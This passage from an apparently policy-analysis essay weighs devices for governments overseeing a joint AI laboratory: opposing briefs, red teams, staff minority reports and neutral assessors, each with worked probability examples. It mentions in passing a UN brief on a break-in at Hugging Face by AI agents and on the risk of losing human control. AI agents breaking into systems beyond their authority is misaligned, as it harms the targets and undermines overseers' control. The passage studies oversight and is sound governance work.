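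This gives the governments' nominees a right to a minority report, but the rules don't extend it to the writers, whom the chair appoints and who have studied the evidence most closely. The right also comes late, when an adviser can put an objection to a near-final draft on record but can hardly ask for a new test.

The UK government (2025) said that the January 2025 edition followed the agreed procedures. The latest edition, the *International AI Safety Report 2026* by Bengio, Clare and colleagues, came out in February 2026. Twenty-nine countries, the UN, the OECD and the EU each nominated an adviser, and more than 100 experts contributed. The independent experts had full discretion over the content, so no government could veto any of it.

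The newer body is the UN's Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), whose 40 members promise not to take instructions from any government. Its mandate is to document consensus and disagreement. It published a Preliminary Report in July 2026, about four months after its first meeting. The members described the text as a "broad consensus" and added that none of them was expected to endorse every point. A minister cannot tell from that description whether 39 members agreed with a particular sentence or only 25.

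In *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026) complained that the panel had smoothed over its disagreements, and asked it to publish a rule for minority positions and define how much agreement counts as consensus. The General Assembly left such matters open. Oweke writes in *The UN’s AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the panel's leaders have to write its rules of procedure because governments could not agree on detailed principles. An Oxford submission, *Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, had suggested an advisory council that could add dissenting footnotes. A related paper, *UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI Input* (2025), would also have let the council rewrite the report by a two-thirds vote. The panel allows less political involvement than that. Its *FAQ* states that its findings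 are not subject to UN review or approval.

In September the panel released its first thematic brief, on the break-in at Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents. *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior* (Tucker, Dignum and Ericson, 2026) quotes the brief's statement on the largest disagreement: some experts consider human marginalisation or extinction plausible, others consider it highly unlikely, and no reliable estimate exists. The statement is accurate, but the panel could have written it whether the technology was dangerous or safe, so reading it should barely change anyone's estimate of the danger.

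The panel's brief, *AI Agents, Misalignment and the Risk of Losing Human Control*, gives no probability or date for a severe loss of control and offers options instead of recommendations, as the panel explains on its page for the brief. This restraint suits a body that serves every government in the UN, but it is less useful to a government that has to vote yes or no. The panel's most recent publication is a November brief on how countries can build AI capacity, which UNIN's *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building* summarises. Its first comprehensive report is due in 2027, according to a press release from the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026).

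Both bodies review existing research, and neither examines particular training runs. They could help the members choose their starting figure of 10 percent, but to revise it the members need someone who has examined this run.

### What each message would do to the vote

Suppose that some of the laboratory's staff would write a minority report in 60 of 100 dangerous cases and 10 of 100 safe ones. Nobody has measured these rates, and the calculation only shows how they matter. A minority report has a likelihood ratio of 0.6/0.1, or 6:

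odds of danger after a minority report = 1/9 × 6 = 2/3, which is a 40 percent chance

If no report appears, the ratio is 0.4/0.9 and the chance falls to 4.7 percent. If fear for their careers silences half of the potential dissenters, in dangerous and safe cases alike, a report still has a ratio of 0.3/0.05, or 6. But the absence of a report then has a ratio of 0.7/0.95, so it lowers the chance only to 7.6 percent.

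A compulsory opposing brief is written whether or not a training run is dangerous, so the members need someone to judge how strong it is. Suppose their own advisers would call the brief strong for 70 of 100 dangerous runs and 30 of 100 safe ones. A strong brief is then 2.3 times as likely for a dangerous run as for a safe one, and it raises the members' estimate of the chance that the run is dangerous from 10 to 21 percent.

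The table shows how three governments with different limits would vote after each message.

| What the members learn | Chance of danger | Refuses above 6% | Refuses above 15% | Refuses above 25% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing new | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| Some staff dissent | 40% | No | No | No |
| No staff dissent | 4.7% | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| No staff dissent, but half are afraid to | 7.6% | No | Yes | Yes |
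| A compulsory brief has arrived | 10% | No | Yes | Yes |
| The brief is strong | 21% | No | No | Yes |
| The brief is weak | 4.5% | Yes | Yes | Yes |

The strong brief does not change the vote of a government with a 25 percent limit. The advisers' verdict would need a ratio above 3 to do that. The advisers may also be hard to find. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI reported that most countries, including many rich ones, lack the expertise to assess frontier models. A government without that expertise may be unable to tell whether a brief is strong or only well written.

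Fear of dissenting among staff has its clearest effect on the most cautious government. When staff raise no objections, that government votes yes if it believes they were free to object, but no if it suspects they were afraid. Managers who want the run to go ahead therefore have a selfish reason to protect dissenters.

As before, a safe run is worth *b* and a dangerous one loses 3*b*. For governments with the 25 percent limit, approving without more advice is worth 0.6*b* on average, and perfect knowledge would be worth 0.9*b*. Refusing whenever staff dissent raises the average to 0.69*b*, but only to 0.645*b* if half the dissenters are too afraid to speak. Fear therefore halves the gain from having a dissent channel, because the members hear fewer warnings.

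A strong brief alone adds nothing for these governments, but a brief can matter in combination with a minority report. If the two are independent, a minority report followed by a weak brief leaves the estimate at 22 percent, and the run goes ahead. The brief then serves as a check on the dissenters, but this raises the average only from 0.69*b* to 0.699*b*. When staff have been silent, a brief would need a ratio of almost 7 to produce a refusal. Argument will rarely achieve that, though a reproducible test failure might. Governments often think of an appointed critic as a substitute for missing dissent, but the critic needs the strongest evidence when dissent is missing.

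Limited time and access make a red team's clean result less informative, much as fear makes the silence of staff less informative. Suppose members put the chance that a system is dangerous at 10 percent, and a team with months and full access finds a serious, reproducible failure in 50 of 100 dangerous systems and 5 of 100 safe ones. A failure raises the estimate to 53 percent, and a clean result lowers it to 5.5 percent. If a team with one week finds only a fifth as many failures in each group, a failure still raises the estimate to 53 percent, but a clean result lowers it only to 9.2 percent.

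### The three devices compared

The next table gives one reasonable version of each device for a joint laboratory. The last column shows which choices are based on evidence and which are inferences.

| | Opposing brief | Red team | Minority report | What the choice rests on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Author | A qualified person who already doubts the run, if there is one | Testers whom the members appoint | Anyone who took part in the assessment | Experiments, for sincere critics; inference, for who appoints them |
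| Access | The staff's data and a log of every test | The system itself, for months | Whatever the author's job already gives | Formal models and a few outside reviews |
| Timing | A sealed estimate first, the brief later | Before the vote, on a smaller system | Any time up to the vote | Inference; the formal models disagree |
| Protection | A fixed term and budget | A contract the director cannot cancel | A direct route to the members and a secure job | Case histories, for the direct route; inference, for the rest |
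| Right of reply | One written reply by the staff and one rebuttal | A second attack after the repair | One written reply by the staff and one rebuttal | Mixed theory and experiments |
| Form of conclusion | A probability and the finding that matters most | A reproducible failure, or a list of everything the team tried | A probability and a test that would change the author's mind | Mostly inference |

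The evidence in favour of sincere critics comes from small groups of students, employees and managers. It seems reasonable to expect ministers to respond the same way, though nobody has tested them. A member state with no specialist could have an AI system draft its brief.

Minority reports have a large practical advantage because the people who write them already know the system and have access to it. Outside critics have to negotiate for access, as METR did with Anthropic. A founding treaty could settle the terms of that access in advance, when no particular training run is at stake and the staff have least reason to resist.

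In cheap-talk models, it is usually better to collect both opinions before either side sees the other's, while in models of evidence it is better for the critic to start from the staff's finished case. The sealed estimate is meant to provide both benefits. The critic records a probability before reading the recommendation, then looks for evidence against it. Members could compare the critic's first and final estimates. No one has tested this arrangement experimentally on a question like theirs.

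The cases from Israel and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission support giving dissenters a way to bypass their superiors. Protecting dissenters is more complicated in an international laboratory, because many staff may be on loan from national ministries. A ministry can end the career of someone it has lent, and it may have told its representative to vote for the proposal that person opposes. The director has that power only over permanent staff. A rule against retaliation would therefore have to bind the governments as well as the laboratory.

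A right of reply is fair to the staff and can correct simple mistakes. In one formal model, a rebuttal lets the members learn more, but in the experiments with AI critics, nearly all the benefit came from the first critique. A single written exchange is a compromise between those results, and it limits how much either side can prolong the process.

When a critic gives a conclusion in numbers, members can check the critic's record later. The report should also separate the new evidence from the critic's starting opinion, because two governments may disagree about the risk before they read it. If the critic writes that a test result is six times as likely from a dangerous system as from a safe one, a government that started at 10 percent moves to 40 percent, and one that started at 2 percent moves to 11. The second government could not work out its own figure if the critic wrote only "I put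 the danger at 40 percent." The first page should also state how many experts hold each view, so that one brief on each side does not look like an even split.

### Members with different limits

George wrote his theory of multiple advocacy for a president, who has one set of preferences, but a joint laboratory has several decision-makers. An objection there matters only if it persuades a government whose vote counts.

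From a starting estimate of 10 percent, a message needs a likelihood ratio of 1.6 to change the vote of a government with a 15 percent limit, 3 for one with a 25 percent limit, and 7.4 for one with a 45 percent limit. Suppose that three of the smaller governments among Forethought's nine founders have a 15 percent limit and the other six, including the United States, have a 25 percent limit. The strong brief then persuades only three governments, and the run goes ahead even if it counts as a major decision. The same brief would stop the run if every founder had a veto. The minority report would stop it under either rule.

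Founders who want opposing briefs to matter could therefore lower the number of governments needed to refuse a run. That would also stop more safe runs. A milder version would let a minority of members demand a further test or a smaller first step, but not refuse the run. This is an inference from the arithmetic, and no existing laboratory has tried it.

The same differences complicate the choice of critic. A government with a 15 percent limit will want a more worried critic than one with a 45 percent limit, and a majority could appoint someone who shares its view. It would be safer if the members who are most inclined to refuse chose the author of the opposing brief, and the whole membership appointed the red team. The other members would then know which way the author leaned and could allow for it. In the formal models, a critic is more useful when the members know the critic's bias than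 when they have to guess it.

### Secrecy between members

Allies do not always show each other their AI systems. *Britain's AI testers return as calls for oversight widen* (Linford, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the US government dropped a request that US laboratories withhold new models from Britain's AI Security Institute. The two countries share intelligence more closely than almost any others, and a joint laboratory might include governments that trust each other much less.

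Suppose one member's intelligence service runs a secret test and the system fails it. For governments cleared to see the result, the failure has a ratio of 6 and raises the chance of danger to 40 percent. The others have only the member's report. If they think that member would report a failure in 60 of 100 dangerous cases but also in 30 of 100 safe ones, because it wants the run stopped anyway, the ratio is 2 and their estimate rises only to 18 percent. Governments with the same limits and starting beliefs would then vote differently because of their security clearances.

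A shared group of cleared assessors could reduce the gap. They would read the secret material, repeat the test if they could, and tell every member whether the failure was real and how much it should matter. The uncleared governments would still have to trust the assessors, as the public has to trust METR about the pages that Anthropic redacts. But each of these governments could nominate an assessor, which the public cannot do. They might also insist that no member base its vote on evidence the assessors have not seen, though nobody could enforce such a rule.

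Secrecy also hides patterns in incidents. The UN panel pointed out in its September brief that no single organisation or country sees enough incidents to identify every emerging pattern. The panel cannot fill every gap, because its mandate excludes military uses of AI, which may be what the most secretive members are worried about.

### A small pool of experts

Few people understand frontier systems well enough to criticise them, and the same names recur. Yoshua Bengio, a computer scientist, chairs the International AI Safety Report, co-chairs the UN panel and co-wrote the blueprint for bridge powers. The 2026 safety report lists at least three other panel members, Teresa Ludermir, Balaraman Ravindran and Bernhard Schölkopf, among its contributors. This overlap is not improper, but if the panel and the safety report agree, governments should not count that as two separate opinions.

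Financial ties further reduce the pool of independent experts. According to Oweke, four of the panel's forty members have their main jobs at large US technology companies. Ahmed (2026), in *UN Acknowledges 'Conflicts' of Interest After Byline Times Exposes AI Panel’s Ties*, reported that the panel had close ties to donors who had financed the AI companies it assessed.

Overlap between experts can make a second dissent much weaker evidence of danger. Suppose the chance of danger is 10 percent before either of two experts reports, and each dissents in 60 of 100 dangerous cases and 10 of 100 safe ones. One dissent raises the chance of danger to 40 percent. If the experts judge independently, two dissents are 36 times as likely in a dangerous case as in a safe one, and they raise the chance to 80 percent. If the second expert simply copies the first expert half the time, because they trained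 together or read the same draft, two dissents raise it only to 49 percent.

The Oxford proposal would let each of the UN panel's working groups include up to three experts with industry ties. Such a limit would involve a difficult tradeoff for a joint laboratory, because people who have worked at a frontier developer are the most likely to share its assumptions but also the most likely to notice what is missing from its test results. Collecting estimates privately before any discussion requires less sacrifice and preserves whatever independence the experts have, but it cannot correct a mistake they all learned from the same teachers.

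Under Forethought's plan, the pool of potential critics would shrink over time because the project's members would ban all frontier training outside it. Eventually almost everyone with recent experience would have worked for the project or its contractors. Critics cannot be hired at short notice if nobody has trained them, so the members might have to pay for a separate, standing group of researchers whose only job was to study and test the laboratory's systems. Such a group would be expensive, and the case for it is an inference.

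### Dissent as a bargaining tool

A government may object to a training run because it wants something else, such as a larger share of the computing power or a contract for its own companies. It can commission a frightening brief or ask its nationals on the staff to dissent, then withdraw its objection once it has what it wants.

Tactical dissent weakens minority reports as evidence in a different way from fear. Suppose that in 20 of every 100 cases, whether dangerous or safe, a minority report would appear for bargaining reasons, in addition to the sincere dissents. Reports then appear in 68 of 100 dangerous cases and 28 of 100 safe ones. The ratio falls from 6 to 2.4, and a minority report raises the estimated probability of danger to 21 percent instead of 40. That is below the 25 percent limit, so the report no longer changes the vote. The absence of a report is as informative as before,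 because anyone who stays silent had neither a sincere nor a tactical reason to object.

So both silence and dissent are less informative, because people may keep quiet out of fear or object as a bargaining tactic. Making dissent easy and safe reduces fear but invites tactical objections, whereas heavy demands on dissenters discourage sincere objections as well as tactical ones.

A joint laboratory could partly solve this problem by accepting minority reports only from named individuals who have worked on the assessment, and letting governments state their political objections elsewhere. Members of the UN panel already serve as individuals and promise not to take instructions, whereas the safety report's original rules give the footnotes to people nominated by governments. The laboratory could also require each dissenter to name a test whose result would end the objection. A sincere critic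 should usually be able to name one, but a government that really wants a contract would be reluctant to, because the laboratory's staff might pass the test.

The members can also remove some of the temptation by fixing shares of computing power and contracts before any vote on a run. None of these measures has been tested in an AI laboratory. The experience of climate science suggests that the problem is serious. Governments approve the summary of each Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change report line by line, and Oweke writes that approval has become harder as the subject has become more political.

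### What the members can afford to wait for

Full climate assessments take six or seven years, and the equivalent biodiversity assessments take about three. The UN's AI panel was much faster with its brief on the Hugging Face incident, which it published on 21 September 2026, about two months after the events. But that brief was an advance unedited version, and the panel's thematic briefs receive less scientific scrutiny than its annual reports. METR's first review of a risk report took ten weeks.

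In the earlier calculation, a working dissent channel raised the average value of the vote from 0.6*b* to 0.69*b*. If using the channel delays the run, the members still gain as long as the delay reduces the benefit of a safe run by less than about 11 percent. If half the would-be dissenters are afraid to use it, that limit falls to about 5 percent. A laboratory that thinks each month of delay reduces the benefit by 3 percent could wait three months in the first case and less than two in the second.

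Members who want the run refused have a reason to ask for more time, and staff have a reason to exaggerate the harm a month's delay would do. A fixed timetable would limit both. The staff would have to submit their case and open their test records a set number of weeks before the vote, and the critic would have to report by a set date even if the work was incomplete. If the staff deliver the data late, the vote should be postponed by the same number of days, because otherwise they could leave the critic too little time to examine it.

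The members' third option is to approve part of the increase and review the decision later, which may reduce what they lose by waiting. The laboratory could continue with a smaller run while the red team worked, and the red team would have an actual system to test. This helps only if the first step is safe enough to take before the red team reports its findings, and if the members remain willing to stop afterwards. Stopping may be harder by then, because they will have spent more money and the staff will have a more impressive system to show them.

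### The case for a single neutral assessor

Instead of these elaborate procedures, the members could appoint one neutral body, give it full access and ask it how dangerous the run is.

A single neutral assessor would be better in several respects. If only a dozen people outside the laboratory can test its systems, one strong team will probably find more than two weak ones. A neutral assessor has no reason to add weak points to its case, and can grade its concerns so that ministers know which ones matter. Ministers would also not receive two opposing documents, which might confuse them or make the experts look evenly divided. Formal theory gives some support too, since a neutral inquiry may beat a contest between advocates when the advocates can distort the facts. The International AI Safety Report has worked roughly this way, with one chair who has the last word, and it has produced assessments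 for about thirty governments without giving any of them a veto.

The model also has two weaknesses that matter more in a joint laboratory. A neutral investigator has little reason to keep searching after reaching a comfortable conclusion, which was Dewatripont and Tirole's argument for paying advocates. A mistaken or captured assessor also misleads every member at once. Suppose a sound assessor would reject 70 of 100 dangerous runs and 10 of 100 safe ones. Its approval would lower the estimated chance that a run is dangerous from 10 percent to 3.6 percent. If there is a one in four chance that the laboratory has captured the assessor, which would then approve anything, approval lowers the estimate only to 5.4 percent. Both estimates are far below the 25 percent limit, but the second would leave the cautious government in the table very little margin.

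Governments must also agree on who is neutral. According to Oweke, during the negotiations over the UN panel, developing countries wanted governments to have some say in its administration and more say in nominating its experts, while richer countries opposed any channel for government influence. A member with 52 percent of the votes in a laboratory might choose the assessor unless the appointment required wider agreement.

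On balance, a neutral assessor with the power to run its own tests looks like a better foundation than a compulsory opposing brief, particularly for members who have nobody to judge whether a brief is strong. The assessor's scientists could still have the right to publish a minority report, which the safety report's first rules gave to government nominees but not to the writers. Anyone trying to capture the assessor would then have to silence the whole team. A separate opposing brief would be most useful for re-examining such a dissent, or when a critic with access to the system has found a failure that the assessor missed. This preference rests on inference from models, small experiments and a short record of reviews, because no group of governments has yet used any of these arrangements to vote on a frontier training run.
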